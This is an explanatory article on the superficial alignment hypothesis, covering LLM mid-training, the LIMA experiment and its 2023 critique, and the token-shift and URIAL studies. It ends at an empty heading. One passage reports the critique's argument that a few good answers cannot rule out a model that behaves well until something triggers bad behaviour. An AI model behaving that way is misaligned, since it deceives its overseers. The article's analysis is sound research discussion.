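# The superficial alignment hypothesis and mid-trained base models

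## How a language model becomes an assistant, and where mid-training comes in

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant, which answers questions and follows instructions, by training it in several phases on very different data. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, is that nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill comes from the first and longest phase, and that later training mostly determines its manner of answering. The claim is easiest to interpret when there are only two phases, a long one on general text and a short one on conversations. Many developers now add a phase between them, called mid-training, which uses both kinds of data.

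### From web text to assistant

LLM-jp-4, a recent Japanese model, illustrates most of the usual training sequence. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents how its smaller version, which has 8.6 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, was trained.

LLM-jp-4 was pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens of web text, code and other material in Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model's vocabulary contains 196,608 of them. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Training minimises the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This objective makes no reference to users or helpfulness. A model that gave every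 token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.2, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

A pretrained model continues documents. After "What is the capital of Japan?" it may produce the answer or four more quiz questions, since web pages contain both. People can still use such a model for tasks through in-context learning, putting examples of the task in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Given the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "house:", a model trained on enough French will probably continue with "maison".

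The team then mid-trained the model on another 1.26 trillion tokens, half from the pretraining corpus and half from a new collection that consists mainly of instructions with responses. For part of that collection, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to rewrite older examples so that answers to mathematics problems include the intermediate steps and answers to coding problems include an explanation. They also halved the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and lowered it to zero over the last part of mid-training. In the same phase, they lengthened the passages the model reads at once from 4,096 tokens to 65,536.

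A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The base model is the checkpoint that a developer uses to start post-training, whatever data it was trained on. A stage-1 checkpoint is the model at the end of general pretraining, before any mid-training. LLM-jp-4's base model has been mid-trained.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example prompts paired with the responses a developer wants. The LLM-jp team collected prompts for dialogue, mathematics, coding and other tasks, and had gpt-oss-120b write reasoning and an answer for most of them. The same model then rated the responses, and the team kept only those that scored five out of five on each of five criteria. The objective is still to predict the next token, but only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, and the user's question serves as context. This stage made two passes over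 about 5.4 billion tokens.

Conversational data have to show whose turn it is, so a chat template marks each turn with fixed markers. In LLM-jp-4's template, a user message consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a second marker, the text "What is the capital of Japan?", and a closing marker. Another opening marker and the word "assistant" follow, and the model writes from there. It puts its reasoning in a section labeled "analysis" and its reply, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", in one labeled "final".

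The last step in training LLM-jp-4 was preference tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. For each response, DPO divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, then takes the logarithm. Training widens the gap between the two logarithms in favour of the better response. If the better response has become twice as likely as it was and the worse one half as likely, the gap is log 4. A constant, β, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Older methods first fitted a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trained against it, whereas DPO and its relatives learn from the preference data directly, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The pairs don't have to come from people.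 For the reasoning mode of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes using answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the better responses and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the worse ones.

The LLM-jp team stopped there, but other developers go on to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task without a response to imitate, a program checks its attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For example, the task might be to explain a concept without using a comma, and the program would only have to look for commas. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, wanted to fine-tune on 15,000 prompts of this sort, which came with rules to check but no solutions. Because fine-tuning needs responses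 to imitate, they used a model already trained with RLVR to write ten candidates for each prompt. Keeping the correct ones and removing duplicates left 37,000 training examples.

Researchers often score models on checkable tasks by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. A second model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50 percent on both measures, so it looks stronger than the first at k = 1 but weaker at k = 16.

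### What counts as mid-training

Mid-training has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They define it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, smaller than the first and larger than the second, that uses more specialised data than general web text but keeps some general data in the mixture. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, give nearly the same definition and add that the objective is still next-token prediction. Both groups distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining by the general data it retains. Continued pretraining shifts the model to a special domain and risks damaging its general abilities.

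In practice, people use the term more loosely. Tu and colleagues note that the phi-3.5 developers used it for a phase of multilingual and long-document data, the Yi-Lightning developers for a controlled shift in the data distribution, and the OLMo 2 developers for a combination of learning-rate and data-mixing techniques. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines mid-training as "capability-oriented continued pre-training", which removes the distinction just drawn. Sources also disagree about long-document training. Wolfe, who writes the newsletter *Deep (Learning) Focus*, lists it as a separate stage, while IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* includes it in the modern meaning of mid-training.

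"Annealing" is often another name for mid-training. Strictly, it means lowering the learning rate towards the end of a training run, but developers commonly bring in their best data at that point, and the term has come to cover the data as well. IBM Research traces mid-training to 2024, when some developers called it a "cool-down" and others called it data annealing. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as a series of "annealing-style phases".

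Because developers use these terms loosely, a model's documentation can describe a base model trained on a great many instructions without using the word "mid-training". According to Mo and colleagues, Yi-Lightning's pretraining ended with a "fast-decay" stage, an eighth of all its tokens, in which the developers introduced early instruction tuning. SmolLM3's developers likewise added instruction and reasoning datasets in what they call the third stage of pretraining.

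### What goes into the mixtures

Much of the mid-training data consists of filtered web pages, code and mathematics, along with synthetic textbooks and long documents. The parts relevant to the hypothesis are those that resemble post-training data. Tu and colleagues describe two main kinds, question-answer pairs and instruction data. The question-answer pairs may include only the answer, a short derivation, or a long chain of reasoning that rechecks earlier steps. The instruction data have the same form as the examples used in SFT. A table by Mo and colleagues lists instruction or question-answer data in these phases for MiniCPM, Phi-4 and Nemotron-4, but none for DeepSeek-V3.

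The share of old data varies just as widely. Tu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose developers used a mix of 70 percent default pretraining data and 30 percent new datasets. LLM-jp-4 used an even split. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 10 percent retained data and 90 percent new data, with coding making up 45 percent of the total.

For models meant to work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the mixture is weighted towards code repositories and records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives the size of this phase as hundreds of billions of tokens in leading coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Nemotron 3.5 Super had a smaller phase of 65.4 billion tokens, and its developers skipped the phase for the related Lightning model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports that the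 developers trained only on the model's own turns in the agent records, not on the tools' replies, which makes this phase more like SFT.

The two phases sometimes share sources. Five of the collections that supplied prompts for LLM-jp-4's SFT also appear in its mid-training corpus, though not always in the same portions or with the same responses. One of them is a set of Japanese school mathematics problems that the team wrote for post-training and then also used in mid-training. The pretraining corpus already contained some text of this kind. According to the LLM-jp-4 report, the second part of that corpus included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

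EngGPT2, an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, goes furthest. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, built its mid-training mixture of 45 billion tokens entirely from public datasets of worked reasoning, and planned to train on it for about 100 billion tokens. They first converted every sample into the project's own chat template, with tags that separate the reasoning from the final answer. The largest dataset, Dolci-Think-SFT-32B, makes up 46 percent of the mixture. The developers of another model, Olmo 3, made it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the same examples count as post-training data in one project and mid-training data in the other. EngGPT2's mixture also contains no general text, so it would hardly qualify as mid-training under the stricter definitions above. Its developers introduced the final version of the template during SFT, after the model had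 already spent a whole phase training on conversations in a template.

SmolLM3 had a similar phase, with a smaller dataset but a longer run. Before SFT, Hugging Face trained it for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, about 140 billion tokens in all, formatted in a common chat template called ChatML.

### How large the phases are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compiled token counts for each training phase of SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. LLM-jp-4 is a third example.

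| Model | General pretraining | Mid-training, including long-context training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion (unique tokens) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 10.5 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 5.4 billion (SFT only, one pass) |

Post-training is below 1 percent of the total in every row. The middle column varies far more, from roughly 28 percent of all tokens for SmolLM3 to 11 percent for LLM-jp-4 and 2.5 percent for Olmo 3. Part of that variation is real, and part depends on where the line between pretraining and mid-training is drawn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides its 150 billion tokens into 100 billion of mid-training and 50 billion of long-context training. SmolLM3's 3.2 trillion includes two large stages that its developers call pretraining, the first of which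 was three-quarters web text.

The post-training figures also need care. Olmo 3's 45 billion probably covers only the SFT dataset for the model's reasoning version, since *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 45.4 billion tokens for that dataset. The count includes prompt tokens, which are excluded from the loss. Hugging Face puts SmolLM3's SFT dataset at 1.8 billion tokens, so the total of 37.5 billion makes sense only if it includes the 35 billion tokens of templated reasoning data, which the company classes as mid-training. Moving those tokens to the middle column leaves about 2.5 billion for post-training.

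## What the superficial alignment hypothesis claims, and the LIMA experiment

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis and built a model, also called LIMA, to test it. The hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with users. By alignment they mean the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, mainly instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than safety in particular.

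A pretrained model gives some probability to many continuations of a question, such as more quiz questions, a forum thread or a helpful reply. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training moves most of the probability to the helpful reply, whose content comes from what the model had already learned.

### Four claims

Zhou and colleagues add the corollary that if alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model. Together, the hypothesis and corollary make four claims: models get nearly all their knowledge from pretraining, they also get nearly all their capabilities from it, post-training selects a format, and a small number of examples is enough to select it.

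Any of these claims could be true while another is false. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on news that postdates its pretraining data, and the model then answers questions about that news using reading skills it already had. That would be evidence against the claim about knowledge but not the claim about capabilities. Reinforcement learning could turn a model that has learned the rules of chess but plays badly into a strong player, giving it a new skill but few new facts. A model trained to decline certain requests might gain neither facts nor skills, yet "format" doesn't describe that change well.

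The claim about small datasets is the one least closely tied to the rest of the hypothesis. If a model shows a skill reliably only after a hundred thousand examples, that claim fails even though pretraining may have supplied the skill. A small dataset can also teach something new, since a single sentence can state a fact that the model has never seen. This matters because LIMA tests the claim about small datasets directly, but tests the claims about knowledge and capabilities only by inference.

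Later restatements of the hypothesis are often stronger than the original. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) state it as the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples can "saturate" its performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and "sufficiently". If a model keeps improving slowly with more fine-tuning data, that refutes the claim of saturation, but it can't refute the claim of sufficiency without a standard for what counts as sufficient.

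Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined, and that its supporters have therefore made seemingly unrelated arguments for it. Some point to how little data it takes to adapt a model, which is the only one of these arguments that LIMA makes. Others point to how few of the model's parameters need to change, or to how much a good prompt can do with no training.

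### How Zhou and colleagues built LIMA

The LIMA experiment started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released a few months earlier. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a single pretraining run of 1.4 trillion tokens on one mixture of data, so this base model is also a stage-1 checkpoint. Filtered web pages made up 82 percent of the mixture, and the rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. The paper lists no instruction dataset. The main web crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so they can't contain its conversations.

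The model had nonetheless seen many questions with good answers. Stack Exchange supplied 2 percent of the mixture, or about 28 billion tokens, and Touvron and colleagues had sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score. They also report that the 65-billion-parameter model could follow basic instructions before any fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues then collected 1,000 prompts with responses. They wanted the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant and the prompts to be as varied as possible. The token shares below are calculated from the average lengths they report.

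| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 34% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 2% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The total is roughly 750,000 tokens, about one for every 1.9 million tokens of pretraining. The researchers were selective about the 750 examples from community sites. From Stack Exchange, they took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, if that answer had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used an article's title as the prompt and its body as the response, and changed the usual opening words "This article" to "The following answer". They picked the Reddit stories by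 hand because popular posts there are often jokes.

The paper describes the other 250 examples as manually written, but 50 of them come from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers only made slight edits to some of these. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves. Many of those responses acknowledge the question before answering it, a format the researchers adopted because it improved the model's performance in early trials. They suspected that it helps the model reason step by step. If so, format and capability are harder to separate than the hypothesis implies, because changing the format affects how much capability a model shows.

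The researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, scheduled for 15 passes over the data, and added a new token to mark the end of each turn. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, normally a sign of overfitting, while ChatGPT's ratings of its responses went up. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes, based on its responses to 50 development prompts. At 32 examples per update, the chosen model had received only about 160 to 310 updates.

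### How LIMA did against other assistants

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by members of the team who hadn't written the training prompts. LIMA and five other models each produced one response per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was significantly better.

In the paper's summary, LIMA's responses were equal to or preferred over those of GPT-4 in 43 percent of cases, Google's Bard in 58 percent, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent. These figures combine wins and ties, while *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical forum post from 2023, gives wins and losses separately.

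| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The crowd workers' votes were fairly consistent. Agreement between them was 82 percent on a shared set of 50 comparisons, counting half a point when only one of two annotators called a tie. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the responses under the same instructions, with similar results. GPT-4 rated LIMA's response above its own in 19 percent of cases.

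Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 automatically generated examples. LIMA, trained on a fiftieth as many examples, won twice as often as it lost, which is good evidence that careful selection can beat quantity for this kind of task. The other models differed from LIMA in both base model and post-training. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could reflect the strength of LLaMA, and its deficit against GPT-4 could reflect a stronger base model, so neither result isolates the effect of RLHF. The researchers also didn't test the most obvious control, LLaMA 65B with a good prompt and no fine-tuning, so the study doesn't measure how much the 1,000 examples contributed.

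The team also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on an absolute scale. Of these, 25 were excellent, 19 met the prompt's requirements and 6 failed. For 43 of the prompts, the training data included an example with a somewhat similar format. To test LIMA on unfamiliar formats, the researchers added 13 prompts to the remaining 7. Of those 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 passed and 4 failed, which is a similar pattern, though the sample is very small.

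### Ablations, and the effect of 30 dialogues

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples because training this model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6.

- For diversity, they compared filtered Stack Exchange answers with wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Stack Exchange gave clearly better results, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.
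- For quality, they compared Stack Exchange answers with and without their filters. The filtered set scored half a point higher.
- For quantity, they kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set, up to 16 times its original size. The grades stayed flat.

The flat curve is the result that bears most directly on the corollary, but the grading scale weakens it as evidence. ChatGPT was instructed to give a 5 to a response that is insightful but poorly organised, and a 6 only if the response is also easy to follow, by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". Because the top score depends on layout, the scale is poorly suited to testing whether more data improves anything else. The experiment also took its added examples from one source. Response quality might plateau with more of those examples even if it would keep improving with more examples of mathematics or code.

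The dialogue test is more persuasive. LIMA's training examples each had a single question and answer, yet the model could hold a conversation to some extent, referring back to earlier turns, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it went wrong within three exchanges. The researchers then collected 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. The new version was better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

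In a smaller trial, LIMA often failed to follow requests for a particular structure until the researchers added six training examples, such as a product page with prescribed headings. It could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user had asked for, though no training example contained a marketing plan.

It is hard to believe that 30 conversations taught a model to keep track of a conversation from scratch, or that six documents taught it what goes into a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned these capabilities in pretraining and that a little supervision brought them out. That is the natural reading of these two cases, although the paper tests only ten conversations and shows only a couple of examples of structured outputs.

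### From the results to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues go much further than these cases. They write that LIMA's results "strongly" support the hypothesis, and that almost all knowledge in language models comes from pretraining. But most of their evidence consists of preferences between answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for parenting advice or a comedy routine. A crowd worker can easily tell which answer is better organised and more pleasant to read. Factual errors are harder to spot, and many of these prompts have no correct answer.

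Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how far human preference and accuracy can diverge in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, released the same month as LIMA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, which had the same pretraining mixture as LIMA's base model, on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 percent after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily tuned version did so 81 percent of the time.

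But the same study supports part of the hypothesis. Broad fine-tuning changed style a great deal and added no measurable knowledge, while larger base models consistently did better. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning helps it extract what it knows. About 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, which fits that conclusion less well. The model might have become better at extracting what it knew, or it might have learned some facts from ChatGPT's answers.

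Zhou and colleagues could have tested the claims about knowledge and capability more directly with benchmarks, but the LIMA paper reports no benchmark scores for LIMA. Touvron and colleagues had already published scores for the base model, including 50.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 63.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. If the hypothesis is right, LIMA should have scored about the same as its base model, as long as the tests elicited the knowledge each model had. Any difference would need careful interpretation, because Touvron and colleagues found that brief instruction tuning raised the MMLU score to 68.9 percent, which could reflect new knowledge or better use of old knowledge.

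LIMA's success with 1,000 examples also doesn't establish a claim about capabilities in general. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that LIMA's tests mostly concern chat, where a model needs little more than a cosmetic change to do well. The experiment leaves open how many examples a model needs to become good at proofs or programming, and whether those examples would teach it anything new.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

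*Less is less for alignment* called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". Its author objected to the lack of benchmarks and to combining ties with wins, especially since a "tie" meant only that neither response was significantly better.

To remove the ties, the author assumed that the strength of an annotator's preference for LIMA follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 1. The annotator votes for LIMA when the preference is above some threshold *t*, votes for the other model when it is below −*t*, and otherwise declares a tie. The observed win and loss rates then determine *m* and *t*. Against GPT-4, LIMA won 18 percent of the comparisons, so *m* − *t* is about −0.92, and lost 57 percent, so *m* + *t* is about −0.18. This puts *m* at about −0.55, which means an annotator forced to choose would pick LIMA 29 percent of the time. The same calculation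 gives 34 percent against Claude, 45 against Bard, 54 against DaVinci003 and 64 against Alpaca. These numbers depend on the assumed distribution, and discarding the ties instead would give 24 percent against GPT-4. With either method, LIMA loses to the three strongest opponents, though this is easy to miss in the paper's summary.

The author also argued that average preference is the wrong measure for RLHF, since developers use it largely to prevent rare but serious failures. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers most of the time but abuses its user the rest of the time could win a comparison based on average preference. Zhou and colleagues similarly concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak response.

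The post's author also argues, on more theoretical grounds, that a small set of good answers can't make a model reliably harmless, because the same answers are consistent with a writer who behaves well until something triggers bad behavior. One commenter replied that the hypothesis doesn't include any guarantees. The author answered that the corollary does include the word "sufficiently", but granted that the LIMA paper never defines it and that the paper's standard might be as low as responding safely 80 percent of the time, the rate LIMA achieved on 30 sensitive prompts.

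Commenters on the post pointed out in LIMA's defence that GPT-4 was the best model available, so matching or beating it in 43 percent of comparisons was respectable for a model with so little post-training. They added that human judgment may be more trustworthy than benchmarks whose questions have leaked into training data. Another commenter noted that tests such as MMLU measure capability, which alignment training is unlikely to improve, and the author agreed that they don't test alignment.

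That last reply defends LIMA as an assistant better than it defends the hypothesis. If alignment training leaves capability alone, benchmark scores should stay flat, and a large gain from post-training would count against the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data, and the model solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 46.5 percent after fine-tuning on the same number of mathematics examples. Yet a GPT-4o judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4 percent of the time.

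## Format: what prompts and token comparisons show about base models

The LIMA study left open how much of an assistant's behaviour a base model can already produce. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared tuned models with their bases one token at a time and tried to replace tuning with a prompt. If post-training only selects a format, a tuned model and its base should disagree mainly about tokens that set the format, and a prompt that demonstrates the format should reproduce most of the effect of tuning.

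### Comparing two models token by token

The comparison measures token distribution shift, the difference between the next-token probabilities of a base model and its tuned version in the same context. The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and the answer so far, and check how highly the base model ranks the answer's next token. A position is unshifted if that token is the base model's first choice, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

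Suppose a user asks which planet has the most moons, and the tuned model answers "Great question! Saturn has the most moons." With invented ranks, the comparison might come out like this:

| Token | Rank in the base model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 40 | shifted |
| question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | 1 | unshifted |
| Saturn | 2 (after "Jupiter") | marginal |
| has | 1 | unshifted |
| the | 1 | unshifted |
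| most | 1 | unshifted |
| moons | 1 | unshifted |
| . | 1 | unshifted |

"Great" ranks low because compliments rarely follow quiz questions on web pages. After "Great", "question" is easy to predict. Seven of the nine positions are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted.

Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat's answers were the ones the base model ranked first, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The remaining 7.8 percent were "shifted" tokens, which ranked lower. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, another tuned version of it, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7 percent across the three pairs but give 5 to 8 percent in their conclusion, which fits better with the 7.8 percent for Llama-2-7B-chat.

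The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", which open an answer politely, introduce a list, signal a refusal or lead into a closing reminder. Words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about dogs, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's weight and length. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice had an average rank better than fifth among the base model's predictions.

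Lin and colleagues describe both base models as trained without instruction or preference data, but this is hard to confirm because neither developer has published its training corpus. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, 2024) note that they had no guarantee that Llama-2-7B had not been deliberately instruction-tuned.

### What the percentages leave out

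In this comparison, the base model only ranks tokens at each position in an answer written by the tuned model, and every tuned token in the context makes the next one easier to predict. This could partly explain why the models agree more later in an answer. It also means that the base model can agree with the tuned model at a high percentage of positions but give a very different answer when writing its own. In the invented example, the base model would have chosen "Jupiter" instead of "Saturn" and got the question wrong, although only one position in nine counts as shifted.

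A base model generating text on its own would soon diverge from the tuned model's answer. If each token had an independent 77.7 percent chance of being the base model's first choice, greedy decoding from the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens of the tuned answer only 8 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since disagreements cluster at the start. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

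Ranks also don't show how confident each model is. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, exp(*H*/*N*), where *H* is the entropy of a model's answers to a prompt and *N* is their length in tokens. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to ten at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. So both models may rank the same token first even when the tuned model is nearly certain of it and the base model, if sampled, would usually pick another. Yang and colleagues also found that a base model's branching factor dropped quickly when its answer began with a short opening in the tuned style. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that the base model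 already has this narrower way of answering and needs only a cue to use it.

Models trained with RLVR provide a more direct test of how much a few tokens can matter. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with the RLVR recipes SimpleRL and DAPO. On answers written by the trained models, the base and trained models gave almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and 83 percent for DAPO. The team then had the base model write answers, with the trained model supplying the token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set threshold.

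On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model answered 8 percent correctly. Replacing 3.9 percent of its tokens with SimpleRL's, about 38 per answer, raised its accuracy above 25 percent, which is SimpleRL's own level. Matching DAPO's 44 percent required replacing 7.8 percent of the tokens. In the reverse experiment, substituting about 29 base-model tokens per answer was enough to lower SimpleRL's accuracy to 8 percent.

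Lin and colleagues' method would classify most of these decisive positions as unshifted or marginal. Where the probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was still among the base model's top three in over 80 percent of cases for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. The substituted words also tended to look interchangeable to a human reader. A word that appears purely stylistic may therefore affect more than the style of an answer.

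The experiment supports one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since reinforcement learning rarely promoted tokens to which the base model had assigned a very low probability. The Qwen team goes further and describes the better lines of reasoning as accessible to the base model. But the base model reached them only with help from the trained model, which determined where to intervene and what to write there.

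### Comparisons on newer base models

The base models Lin and colleagues studied date from 2023, and few comparisons cover more recent ones. The Qwen team extended its analysis to Qwen3-8B-Base and Mistral-Small-24B, both from 2025, and found the same pattern of sparse changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to Qwen3-14B-Base. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to math problems, and trained another on the same problems by reinforcement learning, using only the final answers.

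Reinforcement learning shifted relatively few tokens, notably logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many more, including words irrelevant to the problem. Yet the two copies improved by similar amounts on AIME 2024, from 13 percent to 55.7 percent with reinforcement learning and 52 percent with SFT. The number of shifted tokens is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's performance has changed.

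Alibaba hasn't released the training data for these Qwen models, so the comparisons can't separate what the models learned from general text from what they learned from instructions or worked reasoning. There seems to be no published comparison for a base model released in 2026, and none that scores the same tuned answers against both a stage-1 checkpoint and the mid-trained base model made from it. The latter would be the most useful experiment for this question. If mid-training had already taught a model to begin with "Great question!", the token "Great" would count as unshifted, and post-training would look more superficial only because the model had learned some of the same behavior earlier.

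### Replacing tuning with a prompt

In Lin and colleagues' second line of evidence, the base model writes the whole answer itself instead of predicting each next token in an aligned model's answer. Their method, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every question. These contain a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and three example questions with answers. The questions are about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two have a friendly opening and a numbered list, and the third is a refusal that includes a better suggestion.

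The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table shows the averages over all six scores.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
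| Mistral-7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 with examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 for their similarity to each question. It scored higher with URIAL's three fixed examples, though these were unrelated to most of the questions. Mistral-7B did as well with a different set of three in the same style as with the original three, scoring 4.64.

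This is strong evidence that showing a base model the right format can make it a passable assistant, but weaker evidence that tuning adds nothing else. The examples copy the style of the judge's own model family, which may have helped URIAL's scores, although a human evaluation's results were in the same direction. Lin and colleagues also found that open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they concede that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

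### URIAL on a standard benchmark

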